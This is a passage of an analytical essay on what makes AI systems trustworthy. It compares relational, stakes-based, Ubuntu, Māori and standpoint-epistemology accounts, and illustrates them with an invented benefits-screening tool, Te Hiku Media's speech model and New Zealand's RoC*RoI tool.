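### Finding out what people need

Even an honest and competent expert can answer the wrong question. In *Cooperative Epistemic Trustworthiness*, DiMarco (2023) argues that trustworthy experts must judge whether their knowledge suits the task. They cannot do this without knowing what the task is, so they need good reasons to think they understand the aims and values of the people they serve.

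Simply asking may not be enough. In one of DiMarco's examples, a new cyclist asks for the fastest bicycle in the shop but plans to take long rides on dirt roads. A racing bike would be exactly what he asked for, but a trustworthy owner would ask about his plans and suggest something with larger tires. In another example, a city resident asks an epidemiologist what people in a neighbourhood with fewer COVID-19 deaths are doing differently. "They wear masks more" might be true. But if environmental racism has also left her own neighbourhood with more underlying illness, that answer hides an explanation she might care about more, along with the possibility of holding industry or regulators responsible.

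DiMarco rejects two common shortcuts. In the first, experts decide what is in people's best interests and ignore what those people value. In the second, experts offer a menu of options but still control what is on it. DiMarco wants a conversation in which both sides revise their views and the audience can add options or refuse the research altogether. Asking benefits applicants to choose between two error rates would be offering them a menu, whereas in a conversation they might raise the problem of fluctuating illness, which neither error rate captures.

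A US research network tried something close to this when it studied racial disparities in premature birth, infant mortality and birthweight. Academics and community representatives spent two years getting to know each other before refining the research framework together. When they disagreed, the members at each site deliberated and cast one collective vote. The resulting framework covered fathers as well as mothers, recognised communities' resources as well as their stress, and put less emphasis on specific biochemical pathways. DiMarco calls the process imperfect and asks whether community members could refuse research after losing a vote. The example shows that collaboration can change what researchers study, but not whether it gave the communities more reason to trust the results.

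### How stakes change the verdict

People can agree on a system's accuracy and still be right to disagree about whether it is trustworthy. Diego Gambetta, whom Jones criticises, calls someone trustworthy if the probability that they will benefit us, or at least not harm us, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. How high it must be depends on what each of us could gain or lose.

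The invented benefits tool from the previous section illustrates this. Of 1,000 applicants in Group A, it correctly flags 160 and correctly leaves 640 alone, so it is right 80% of the time. It is also right for 80% of the eligible applicants in Group A and wrongly flags the rest.

Let *p* be the chance of a correct output, *G* the gain from a correct output and *L* the loss from a wrong one, both compared with not having the tool. On average, accepting the tool is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. That is positive only if:

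*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose a correct output saves the agency an hour of staff time and a wrong one wastes an hour. *L* equals *G*, so the threshold is 0.5. The tool clears it easily and saves an average of 0.6 hours per application. Now suppose a correct output brings an eligible applicant's payment a week sooner, while a wrong flag delays it by nine weeks. *L* is nine times *G*, so the threshold is 0.9. The tool falls below it and delays payment by an average of one week. An eligible applicant in Group B has the same stakes but a 91% chance of a correct result, so the tool just passes for that applicant.

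A defender of the tool could object that somebody has to decide which applications to examine, and human officials make mistakes too. If an official's correct and incorrect decisions have the same consequences as the tool's, *G* and *L* don't affect the comparison, and an applicant should prefer whichever is right more often. This is a good objection to judging a tool against perfection. But the stakes matter when the tool and the official make different kinds of mistake. Even if both are right equally often, an agency worried about fraud may prefer the one that misses fewer ineligible people, while an eligible applicant prefers the one that wrongly flags fewer eligible people.

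The formula also leaves out motive. While inspectors are watching, a supplier that keeps its tool accurate only for them gets the same result as one that takes applicants' dependence seriously. Recourse affects the result only through *L*. If the agency corrected wrong flags within three weeks instead of nine, the threshold for eligible applicants would fall to 0.75, and the tool would pass without any change to its software. But a quick correction does not give applicants a hearing at which they can dispute the agency's reasons.

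Above all, the formula describes a choice that applicants do not have. The agency decides whether to use the tool, and people who need the money apply anyway. Jones uses the term "inescapable dependencies" for situations in which people have to count on an outcome despite grave doubts. The number of people who use a system is therefore weak evidence of whether they trust it or should.

### From the software to the institution

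Jones's definition is open to Ryan's objection that software cannot be moved by anyone's dependence on it. Relational accounts deal with this by looking at the people and organisations that use the software. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) says these accounts redefine trust in AI as trust in relationships that AI mediates. It concedes that writers on AI ethics have rarely turned the idea into principles that developers could use. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, also found that researchers were starting to treat trustworthiness as embedded in institutions, with harms and accountability falling unevenly across the population.

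In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, Alfano and Huijts apply Jones's definition to technology companies and public bodies. They add that people can respond to someone's needs only if they know about them, and that every link in communication adds a chance of error or bias. A screener who speaks to callers is a few steps from the family, and a developer working from county records is further away. Being close does not guarantee a good response, since an official may understand an applicant's needs and still ignore them.

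Alfano and Huijts also explain how trust can pass through intermediaries. If C trusts B, and B vouches for D, C has some reason to trust D, although not a conclusive one. Certificates and outside evaluations can work this way. But the chain has to begin with someone the truster already trusts, so an evaluator the agency chose and paid may give an applicant little reason for confidence.

A more detailed method comes from Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. They assess the organisation and its software together, using three qualities from research on trust in organisations. *Ability* is competence at the task, *benevolence* is concern for the truster's interests, and *integrity* is keeping to values that the truster finds acceptable. They cross these with four criteria from the US National Science Foundation to form a grid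 of questions. In the grid, "fairness" concerns how outcomes fall across groups, while "ethics" concerns whether favourable decisions go to the people who deserve them. For a bank that uses AI to help decide on mortgages, the questions include:

| | Fairness | Ethics | Accountability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Does the system have the data to make equitable decisions? | Can it take account of an applicant's personal situation? | Does it collect what regulators need to check its decisions? | Can applicants understand its criteria? |
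| Benevolence | Does its design help people like me? | Does it look for mitigating reasons behind a missed payment? | Do corrections follow when someone finds a problem? | Do its explanations help applicants succeed next time? |
| Integrity | Are its fairness calculations honest? | Does it avoid using optional information against applicants? | Are its justifications truthful? | Is its disclosure clear and complete? |

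The middle row differs most from a list of principles because its answers depend on who is asking. Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose system favours married applicants. A married couple who oppose this discrimination could rate the system high on benevolence, because it serves their interests, but low on integrity. A single applicant would have reason to rate it low on both.

The grid has a weakness as a test of institutions, because most of its questions concern the AI but many of the answers depend on the bank. For instance, whether an applicant can get a correction depends on staff, budgets and complaints procedures. People outside the organisation will find the grid most useful if they ask each question of everyone involved, including the developer, the agency and the office that hears appeals.

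Without questions like these, an organisation can easily treat its own satisfaction as sufficient. Amrute, Caplan and colleagues observe in *Trust Issues*, a 2025 anthology from the research institute Data & Society, that AI systems often need only prove useful to the institutions that deploy them, not trustworthy to the people their decisions affect.

### The charge of relativism

If a system is trustworthy only to someone, it may seem to follow that it is trustworthy to anyone who trusts it, which would make overtrust impossible. Singh and Mayer are open to this objection because they define trustworthiness as the truster's own evaluation.

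The other relational accounts avoid this problem by making trustworthiness depend on a person's position (their stakes, their dependence and how a system treats people like them) rather than on their opinion. Jones compares trust to fear, which is a fitting response to danger. Danger varies from person to person, since a river that an adult can wade across may drown a small child, however confident the child is. An eligible applicant in Group A who is happy with the benefits tool is mistaken about the risk, and so is one in Group B who thinks it will probably slow down their payment. Singh and Mayer's grid also works better on this reading, because whether a system's design helps people like me is a question of fact that I could get wrong.

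Scheman also argues that some distrust is unjustified. Someone who rejects climate science after hearing only partisan attacks on it should have known better, but someone whose community has been harmed by scientific institutions may have good reason for doubt.

Values make it harder to separate a person's position from their opinions. DiMarco thinks experts must serve their audience's values, and values look much like opinions. But although a person's values affect what counts as a gain or a loss, they don't determine whether the system produces it. Data sharing harms an applicant more if they care more about privacy than speed, but whether the agency shares the data is still a matter of fact. DiMarco also expects people to revise their values as they learn more, so someone's first survey answer may not be final.

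The relational account is still incomplete. In a note to a draft of the paper, DiMarco says that scientists need not be trustworthy to every audience, and gives racist audiences as an example. That is sensible, but the reason for excluding racists has to come from a moral standard that applies whatever the audience thinks, not from their finding the scientists untrustworthy. Jones accepts that trustworthiness can serve bad ends, so that someone can trust a system is not enough to justify using it. The account also doesn't explain what to do about a tool that is trustworthy to Group B and untrustworthy to Group A, because it gives no rule for combining the two verdicts.

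### Whether a list could include stakes and context

Supporters of principle lists might accept most of this and add a requirement that a system be accurate enough for each affected group, given what that group could lose. The benefits agency would then have to test the tool against the applicants' threshold of 0.9 as well as its own threshold of 0.5. An expert could run that test, which would reveal the problem in Group A.

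Simion and Kelp's theory in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) could support such a list. They define trustworthiness by the obligations that come with a system's function, and the context determines which obligations matter and how strongly the system must be disposed to meet them. For instance, whether a doctor counts as trustworthy may depend on whether patients or the hospital's stakeholders are asking, because they have different practical interests. Different lists would then suit different systems and settings, but trustworthiness would still not be a relationship.

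This accommodates much of the relational account, but it does not settle whose context counts. An official could truthfully call the benefits tool trustworthy by the agency's standards while an applicant truthfully denied it by their own, and a regulator would have to choose between the two sets of standards. The tool's function raises the same difficulty. If designers built the tool to cut spending, and the agency kept it because spending fell, its function could be to cut spending. Its obligations would then include nothing that the applicants wanted from it.

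A list could set the context by rule, for example by always using the stakes of the group with the most to lose. But someone would still have to identify those stakes, and DiMarco's examples suggest that experts cannot do this reliably on their own. Affected people would have to help complete the list.

Whether anything would still be missing depends on how much motive matters. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker holds that people are trustworthy if they act as they should, even if partly from fear of penalties. If she is right, a detailed and well-enforced list could capture nearly everything an applicant needs. If Jones is right, an agency that complies only because of the penalties resembles the merchant, and its applicants have reason to worry about any decision the list doesn't cover or the regulator doesn't check. Walker's standard is easier to apply to a public body because outsiders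 can observe what an agency does more easily than why it does it. But no list covers every case, and applicants will depend on the agency's discretion in the rest.

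## African and Māori accounts of trust as a communal relationship

Many African and Māori writers on AI start with a community and its history with the institution that wants to use a system, whereas Jones's definition of trustworthiness concerns one party that counts on another. These writers hold that trust between the community and the institution grows or breaks down over years, so nobody can certify it at a single moment.

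*Beyond Abstract Compliance* treats trustworthiness itself as something people experience in their dealings with others. It therefore rejects the separation a defender of certificates might draw between assessing a system and making a claim about anyone's trust. A more modest claim is easier to defend. A certificate describes a system on a particular date, and an institution can later change how it uses the system, even though the software could still pass the same tests. West, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making*, give the example of a system that an agency builds to find people who need extra support and later uses to find people to punish.

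### Ubuntu and four principles for developers

According to Ubuntu, an African philosophy, people become persons through their relationships with others. Scholars call the wider group of such ideas "Afro-communitarian" or "Afro-relational". These ideas give moral weight to mutual care and the good of the community, while also holding that every individual has dignity.

*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) summarises the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso's account of trust. On his account, the truster is optimistic that the other party will act with goodwill, and the other party shows that it is willing to do what the truster expects. Both are vulnerable, because trust sets moral standards for how each treats the other. The truster need not be certain that the other party can succeed, only that it will try and has the truster's interests at heart. The Stanford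 Encyclopedia's conditions for trust, by contrast, include competence. Ewuoso's account would be a risky basis for judging medical software, since a well-meaning clinic can harm patients with a bad diagnostic tool.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* draws on Ubuntu for four principles, all of which depend on developers working with a community over a long period:

- Communitarianism: the system should serve the community's well-being, and the community should take part in the main decisions about it. Members of a community may live near one another, or may share a religion, an ethnic identity or practices of solidarity.
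- Respect for others: everyone has dignity, whatever their capacity for reasoning. Developers should seek the community's collective consent as well as each person's own.
- Integrity: developers should do what is right even when the law does not require it, keep records that others can check, and take responsibility for harm.
- Design publicity: developers should explain from the outset how the system works, why they designed it that way and what values it reflects.

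### An antibiotic tool from first workshop to daily use

The paper applies these principles to an imagined tool that helps doctors decide when to prescribe antibiotics. Before anyone builds it, patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers meet to agree on its purpose, which might be to reduce inappropriate prescriptions without making patients' outcomes worse. Clinicians and the community then help choose the data. They might include local patterns of drug resistance, but ask whether the tool needs each piece of personal information, such as a patient's earlier prescriptions. Patients can also refuse, without penalty, to let anyone reuse their data.

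During design, doctors and patients try out the tool's explanations on realistic cases, and developers record why they chose one format over another. The group also chooses the tests. Besides counting inappropriate prescriptions, it might check whether the tool delays treatment or sends so many alerts that doctors start to ignore them. The group also helps plan the "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They might misdescribe a patient's symptoms to obtain an unnecessary antibiotic, or look for ways someone could use the tool's advice to coerce patients.

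Once the tool is in use, a dashboard shows doctors how often it fails, so this account of trust again includes competence. A committee that represents everyone involved reviews the tool periodically, and developers can return to an earlier version if an update makes the tool less accurate. If bad advice harms a patient, the team responsible must admit it, investigate and try to repair the damage.

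Antibiotics are a good test of whether a communal account adds anything to one based on individual stakes. A patient with a mild infection may want a prescription just in case, but unnecessary prescriptions help resistant bacteria spread. A tool that prescribes generously could look trustworthy to each patient and still harm the town. A communal account includes that harm from the start, but it does not determine how cautious the tool should be if patients and pharmacists still disagree after the workshop.

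The paper's other example is an AI tutor for schools in South Africa and Namibia. The principles rule out a tutor meant to replace teachers, because education in the Ubuntu tradition is something people do together. Such a tutor would fail at the first stage, however well its pupils did in exams. None of the European guidelines' seven requirements clearly rules it out.

Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper acknowledges that its model is theoretical and includes no measures of trust. It therefore can't show whether developers who followed these steps would earn more trust, or how much the extra work would cost a small clinic.

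### What African AI professionals mean by trust

Amugongo and colleagues studied how Africans who work with or study AI think about trust. In 2023 they sent an online questionnaire to people who had attended the TrustAI workshop in Windhoek, Namibia, or the Trustworthy AI workshop in Ghana, and to contacts at African companies and institutions. They analysed 157 responses from people who grew up in 25 African countries. About 89% of the respondents had university degrees, 60% were men, and 46 worked outside Africa.

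Most of the 36 questions used five-point scales. They covered respondents' hopes and fears for AI, the sources of their values, their trust in particular uses of AI, and the importance of qualities such as accountability and security. Respondents also answered an open question about what trust meant to them.

Respondents were generally optimistic, and 119 agreed that AI would benefit everyone in society. They were less trusting where a system would use personal data, as in lending, hiring or policing. Trust in medical AI varied by where they lived. Of the 111 who lived in Africa, 76 trusted AI used by their local doctor or a national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 who worked elsewhere. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that those abroad may have been more aware of racial discrimination in medicine, and that "local doctor" may imply a long-standing connection for someone who still lives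 in their home country. If so, people answered the same question with different relationships in mind.

The written answers give Ewuoso's account some support. One student described trust as faith that someone will do "their best", even if the outcome is disappointing. But "reliable" and its variants were the most common words, with 34 uses, and "ability" appeared 21 times, so many respondents seem to care about competence. The questionnaire had already used the word "reliable", which may have influenced their answers.

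A sample like this can show that some African professionals combine communal ideas with the international vocabulary of AI ethics, but not how common those ideas are across Africa. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that people who attend a workshop on trust and AI already have an interest in the subject, and that the questionnaire was in English. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that "No one makes it on their own in life", but many Canadians might agree too, and the study had no comparison group. It mainly surveyed people who might build, study or manage AI, so it broadens the range of experts in the debate but provides little evidence of what a patient in rural Namibia would require of a system.

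### Trust between Māori and the state

Māori writers often have the New Zealand state, or "the Crown", in mind. Māori leaders and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and many Māori claims about data and AI rest on rights under that treaty. These claims therefore have a political basis, whereas Ubuntu is a moral philosophy and does not depend on one.

West and colleagues reviewed earlier research for the Digital Council, a body that advised the government, and reported on a *wānanga* (a gathering for discussion) of Māori technology experts in October 2020. The participants pointed out that the Māori language, *te reo Māori*, has several words related to trust but no exact equivalent. Under the definition they were using, that trust is willingness to be vulnerable in the face of risk, they thought it unreasonable to expect Māori ever to trust the government's automated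 decisions. Mitchell Pham, who chaired the council, reported a condition from the discussion: "We will trust the government when they trust us". Participants complained that officials had repeatedly ignored or played down Māori warnings that programmes would cause harm.

One source of distrust is RoC*RoI, a tool that New Zealand's Department of Corrections uses to predict whether someone will be reconvicted within five years. The original version raised a person's score for being Māori. Tom Hemopo challenged it before the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown. In 2004 the department set the weight on ethnicity to zero and adjusted other factors to keep the predictions as accurate. The tribunal thought this answered most of the complaint. West and colleagues disagree, arguing that the other factors now stood in for ethnicity.

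Hemopo also reported that the tool still gave Māori higher scores when he entered details that were identical except for ethnicity. Proxies for ethnicity could raise the average Māori score, but they can't explain a difference between two otherwise identical cases. Either ethnicity still affected the score or the test was flawed, and an independent statistician could have found out which.

Protecting individual privacy may not be enough. Police in New Zealand, for example, test wastewater for methamphetamine and other drugs. The programme complies with privacy law because the results can't identify any individual, but they reveal something about a neighbourhood and can bring more surveillance to it. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, therefore proposes "cultural licence", which depends on the collective trust of Māori and their *iwi* (tribes), alongside the more familiar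 idea of public acceptance.

The wānanga participants wanted an audit that would rate software by criteria Māori had reason to trust, and they wanted care to continue afterwards. One compared an algorithm to a carved post, which comes with a duty of guardianship, or *kaitiakitanga*: "You don't leave a carving alone in the rain". Certification could fit this arrangement as long as someone remains responsible for the system after it passes.

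### A speech model that its makers held back

Te Hiku Media, a radio station and technology developer in Kaitaia, belongs to five iwi in the far north of New Zealand. Its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), describes more than 30 years of broadcasting and recording in te reo Māori. At a meeting in 2013, elders and other native speakers endorsed its move into digital media. Transcribing the archive by hand later took too long, so staff built software to recognise Māori speech. Te Hiku attributes its success in collecting recordings partly to the trust it had built through earlier work.

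Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence requires any benefit to flow back to the source of the data, and it does not release Māori data openly. Kukutai (2024) notes that the licence for one of Te Hiku's speech tools forbids surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori language datasets. OpenAI, by contrast, trained its speech recognition model, Whisper, on audio from the web. That audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, according to Chandran (2023) in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. Te Hiku's staff titled their response *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*.

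*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku decides whether a model is ready. The standard measure is the word error rate, which compares a model's transcript with a correct one. Te Hiku's engineers built a version that improved this rate and handled changes of speaker better. Many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakamua* ("forward") sounds like "hakamua". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but when Te Hiku's language specialists read the new version's transcripts, they found that it sometimes wrote the meaningless "haka mua".

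Te Hiku held the model back. The model also confused the words *ko* and *kua*, but the specialists would have accepted that fault for the time being because the resulting sentences were still grammatical. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English audio had weakened the link between the "h" sound and the spelling "wh". They added about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variety and over 500 hours of artificial audio that switched between languages. This fixed the spelling and further lowered the error rate.

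The specialists caught a fault that an average had hidden, and they had the authority to delay the release because of it. A statistician could now add the regional pronunciation to a standard test, but someone first had to know that it mattered. However, the account comes from Te Hiku itself and includes no outside survey of whether local speakers trust the tool more as a result. Te Hiku, which built the tool, already belonged to the community, an unusual advantage that an agency assessing benefit claims can't gain by copying the licence.

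Other Māori projects are keeping control of data and models. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes plans to give three iwi guardianship of a synthetic voice instead of releasing it publicly. Mathieson (2026), in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*, reports on a storage network for Māori organisations that will be independent of the government.

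### Whether "African" or "Western" trust is one thing

*What is Responsible AI vs. Trustworthy AI for Africans?* (2025), a book excerpt by Damian Eke and co-authors published by ICTworks, lists words for trust in several African languages. The Yoruba word *igbẹkẹle* means dependence, the Swahili *imani* means faith or belief, and the Igbo phrase *ntụkwasị obi* literally means placing one's heart in someone or something. Eke and co-authors take these words as signs of a shared communal outlook. A reader, Caroline Khene, objected below the excerpt that "Africa is a continent, not one country!" English speakers also talk of depending on people and having faith in them, so the translations are weak evidence of a distinctively African idea.

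The survey supports Khene. One statement held that people have the right to do whatever they want without considering how their communities might judge them. Among respondents who grew up in Namibia, 55% agreed, as did 53% of those from South Africa, but 83% of those from Zambia disagreed. Some countries had very few respondents, so the exact percentages mean little, but the answers hardly suggest a single African view. Amugongo and colleagues accept that their sample can't represent the continent, but they think similar traditions, colonial experience and regional cooperation have spread common values across it.

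The idea of a single "Western" view is also doubtful. Baier and Jones, both working in the Western tradition, treat trust as a relationship too, and *Beyond Abstract Compliance* itself draws on feminist ethics of care. Communal accounts contrast more clearly with the individualism of many policy documents than with Western thought as a whole. Māori writers also disagree with one another. Karaitiana Taiuru argues that debates about Māori data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori models of ownership, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's original.

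### Members who disagree with their community

A community that values harmony may make it harder for its members to object. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that communal values and people's sense of their own status can stop them from voicing concerns. At a workshop on the antibiotic tool, a young patient might hesitate to contradict an elder or a doctor, and the others could mistake the patient's silence for agreement.

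*Beyond Abstract Compliance* gives a partial answer in its second principle, which uses "respect for persons" rather than "respect for autonomy" because "respect for persons" covers both communal ties and individual choices. Some research ethics rules in southern Africa require researchers to get the community's consent before asking each individual for theirs. If the antibiotic tool followed that model, a patient could keep their records out of it even after the community had approved the tool.

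That protects someone who wants to refuse the tool, but not someone who wants it after the community has rejected it, such as a patient with frequent infections who might benefit. Sometimes the community's refusal is justified because one person's use can affect others, as with antibiotic resistance or data that exposes a whole family. The community has a much weaker claim to decide when the effects fall mostly on the individual. The paper gives no rule for telling these cases apart, and the people who speak for a community may not represent its minorities.

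### Whether the four principles are another list

Integrity and design publicity look much like the accountability and transparency in the European guidelines. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* admits that its principles may overlap with others, but maintains that its emphasis on relationships makes a difference. It also says that another separate framework would have little impact, so it fits the principles into a development process that software teams already use. Eke and co-authors more openly favour a list. They keep all seven European requirements and add others, including affordability and "decoloniality", which concerns who controls a system's data and who decides how it is designed. Te Mana Raraunga's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty, AI & Algorithms* also includes a set of principles for algorithms.

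These accounts require the community to help write the list, interpret it and return to it over time, though they don't show that communities can do without a list. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* calls for regulations to make collaboration with affected communities compulsory, but without a measure of success, a regulator would struggle to tell a real partnership from a token one.

In 2013, a team reviewed a proposed New Zealand tool for predicting harm to children, using a Māori ethics framework. The team included Rhema Vaithianathan, who later worked on the Allegheny tool, and Tim Dare, who later worked on that tool's ethical analysis. The framework has three levels: consultation, engagement and, as best practice, guardianship by Māori. According to West and colleagues, the reviewers considered only the first two because a government department would run the tool, which made Māori control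 "unobtainable". Cindy Blackstock, of a Canadian organisation for First Nations children, replied that any assessment had to begin with Māori self-determination and consent. A minister stopped a planned study of the tool in 2015, before the government had to choose between these positions.

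## The case for starting from those with most to lose

Māori critics of New Zealand's child-harm tool could appeal to a treaty and to the standing of their iwi. Benefit claimants and rejected borrowers usually have neither, and most of them will never meet. A separate argument on their behalf starts from how much they can lose from a bad decision. *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to criticise the lists of principles, arguing that they describe AI as it looks to people it seldom harms.

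### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Selected experts wrote the most influential accounts of trustworthy AI, including those of the EU and the OECD.
2. These experts see AI from a position in which its benefits are plain and its harms are abstract.
3. Trusting a system means taking a risk, and some people have more to lose than others. Their distrust can be as justified as other people's trust in the same system.
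4. Checking a system against the experts' list does not test for what these people fear. The check can therefore approve a system that they have good reason to refuse.

The first step is mostly documented, although the drafters also invited public comments. The second depends on what Knowles and colleagues call a "view-from-the-top", which the people who hold it rarely notice. To them, bias looks like an occasional fault in a useful product, and a requirement to measure and reduce it seems sufficient. This is a reasonable expectation about people in such positions, but Knowles and colleagues offer no evidence about the individual panel members, some of whom came from civil society.

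Researchers often treat trust in AI as a belief about how well a system works, perhaps influenced by emotion. For the third step, Knowles and colleagues add a "conative" element, the judgments and decisions that dispose someone to trust or not. A claimant with savings can risk trying a new benefits tool and learn from the result, but a claimant without savings might lose their home if the tool fails, so they can reasonably ask for more evidence first.

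The argument so far requires only that stakes are unequal, but Knowles and colleagues also say which groups tend to have the highest stakes, and why. They draw on the sociologist Herbert Gans, who argued in 1994 that labelling people the "undeserving poor" is useful to everyone else, for example because it gives them someone to blame for social problems and a pool of workers who keep wages down. Knowles and colleagues think AI is creating a "digital underclass" that serves similar purposes. People whom a system rates as low-risk feel safer, and a government that uses it to hunt for fraud appears to be dealing with waste. One of their examples is SyRI, a Dutch system that searched many government databases for possible benefit fraud and targeted deprived neighbourhoods.

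"Intersectional" in the paper's title refers to Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that someone who belongs to several disadvantaged groups can suffer harms that are more than the sum of the harms each group suffers. The American stereotype of the "welfare queen" combines prejudices about race, class and gender, so a poor Black mother faces a form of suspicion that a poor White man or a wealthy Black woman does not.

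The account of who benefits is the weakest part of the argument, because almost any policy benefits somebody, and that alone does not explain why the policy exists. But the third step does not depend on this account. It needs only the more modest claim that institutions now adopting AI have treated some groups worse than others, which gives members of those groups reason for caution before the software has ever failed them.

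The fourth step needs a similar adjustment. Knowles and colleagues suggest that trustworthiness may be partly subjective, since two people can be equally justified in opposite attitudes to the same system. But people can have good reason to distrust a sound tool, just as the townspeople had good reason to ignore the boy's last, true cry of wolf. Still, if nobody investigated the harm these people fear, a certificate gives them no reason to be reassured, whether or not the tool would pass a better test.

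Knowles and colleagues describe their account as speculative. They give reasons why a claimant might sensibly distrust a certified system, but they say nothing about how common such distrust is and do not show that claimants distrust these systems for those reasons.

### Revising accountability, transparency and fairness

Knowles and colleagues keep three familiar principles but change what each requires. They describe accountability today as one class of experts reporting to another that it followed the agreed procedure. They would make developers answer to the people who depend on a system, a duty they call stewardship. Developers would start with a problem that the most vulnerable people actually have, listen to what those people value, stay until the solution worked, and assess it with the affected communities before and after launch.

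Transparency usually means publishing what a developer has done. The public can seldom use such documents to judge a system, let alone obtain a remedy. Knowles and colleagues want developers to publish what they still need to find out about possible harms, and whose views they have drawn on so far, so that others can correct them. The researchers also want organisations to accept some vulnerability themselves. A lender's software reduces the lender's risk of an unpaid loan while increasing the borrower's risk of a wrongful refusal, and the lender could at least be open about that trade-off.

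Starting from those with most to lose changes fairness more than any other criterion. The usual tests of fairness compare error rates or outcomes between groups. Instead of non-discrimination, Knowles and colleagues would aim for humility about what software can reveal about a person, and for "empowerment". A benefits agency acting with humility would find out why someone missed an appointment before counting it against them. To empower people, it would use its predictions to find those who need help with their application. But West and colleagues warn that an agency could later use the same predictions to punish people.

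An auditor could check some of these proposals from a list, such as whether a developer has published the gaps in its knowledge or returned to the community after launch, but there is no obvious standard for judging "stewardship" as a whole. Knowles and colleagues also go too far on fairness when they call the very idea of deserving and undeserving people discriminatory. A disability benefit has to distinguish people with disabilities from people without them, and it can do that without judging anyone's character. Their objection is stronger against systems that treat a missed deadline as a sign of dishonesty.

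Knowles and colleagues admit that all this costs money and that no development team can foresee harm from every perspective. Recruiting more varied participants is not enough either. Researchers long excluded women from studies of heart attacks and so understood women's symptoms poorly, but the Tuskegee syphilis study included Black men and harmed them terribly. Knowles and colleagues therefore want people to set the terms on which they take part.

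### How social position can affect knowledge

High stakes entitle someone to ask for more evidence, but they do not show that the person has any evidence to offer. That further claim comes from *standpoint epistemology*, a theory that feminist philosophers developed from Karl Marx's idea that workers are better placed than factory owners to understand exploitation. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, identify its two central theses:

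- The *situated knowledge thesis*: people's place in society systematically shapes and limits what they know.
- The *epistemic privilege thesis*: a position of little power can bring some advantages in knowledge.

In one example, a woman who uses a mobility scooter knows more than most people about which buildings in her city are accessible, because she has to get into them. Her advantage is limited to particular subjects, and using a scooter doesn't help her judge the strength of the city's bridges. *Feminist Social Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Alison Wylie's view that researchers have to investigate, field by field, whether a given standpoint brings an advantage.

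Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explains why good method may not correct for researchers' limited views, as experts might claim it does. When teams with different values repeat an experiment, those differences tend to show up in their results, and the teams can then correct for them. Repeating the experiment does not expose an assumption that every team shares. Harding concludes that the usual standard of objectivity is too weak. "Strong objectivity" would require researchers to study themselves as critically as they study their subject, including how they chose the problem and defined its terms. Since researchers cannot easily see their shared assumptions from inside, Harding advises them to start from the lives of people at the margins.

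The invented benefits tool shows how this could happen. Two audit firms might independently measure its error rate and get the same result, both by comparing its flags with past decisions that the agency regards as correct. If officials had wrongly refused people whose illness comes and goes, both firms would count those people as ineligible, and the tool would score well for repeating the officials' mistake. A third audit of the same kind would not help, but someone who had been wrongly refused could tell the auditors which decisions to check.

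Harding argues that marginalised lives supply "the scientific problems and the research agendas", but not the solutions, which may lie in the decisions of people with more power. A claimant, for example, can report that the agency refused them after a good day without having seen the manual that explains why. People who do not live such lives can also take up these problems. Harding notes that Marx and Engels did not do the kind of labour their theory started from.

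Most standpoint theorists now add an *achievement thesis*, which holds that people earn a standpoint by working together to understand their situation, not automatically by belonging to a group. This answers an early objection that women, for example, lead very different lives and so cannot share a single view of sexism. Under the thesis, comparing those differences is part of how they develop a shared standpoint.

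People can experience a system's failure without understanding its cause, as happened in a British scandal described in *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022). In 2000, the Post Office introduced accounting software that reported missing money at many branches. The Post Office assumed that the people running those branches had stolen it and made them repay the supposed losses. More than 700 cases ended in prosecution before it emerged that the software was faulty. Honest branch managers knew from the start that they had taken nothing, which the Post Office did not know. But they had to compare cases and obtain technical evidence to learn that the software was also failing elsewhere.

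The achievement thesis also affects how a developer should recruit advisers. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, distinguish belonging to a marginalised group from having the standpoint associated with it. A company that adds one disabled person to a panel of ten may not gain that standpoint, because the person may have a different disability from most claimants, may never have claimed a benefit, and may have had no chance to discuss the tool with anyone who has.

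### Including people, giving them weight and deferring to them

Writers and activists draw at least three practical conclusions from standpoint epistemology, often without distinguishing them. One is that experts should include marginalised people in the inquiry, and another is that they should give those people's evidence extra weight on subjects where their position matters. The most demanding is that experts should defer to marginalised people, accepting their judgment in place of the experts' own.

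The case for including people in different positions assumes only that they notice different things. *Strong objectivity* gives experts a selfish reason to include others, since experts will otherwise repeat one another's mistakes. *Epistemic Trust and Social Location* (2006) adds a moral reason, treating the unjust exclusion of others as part of a defect in the excluder's own trustworthiness as a knower. But people who are included can still be outvoted. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe how this happens when developers pay people to label examples of hate speech and then keep only the majority's answer, which can discard the labels of those who know most about the abuse. Some systems built this way have wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic.

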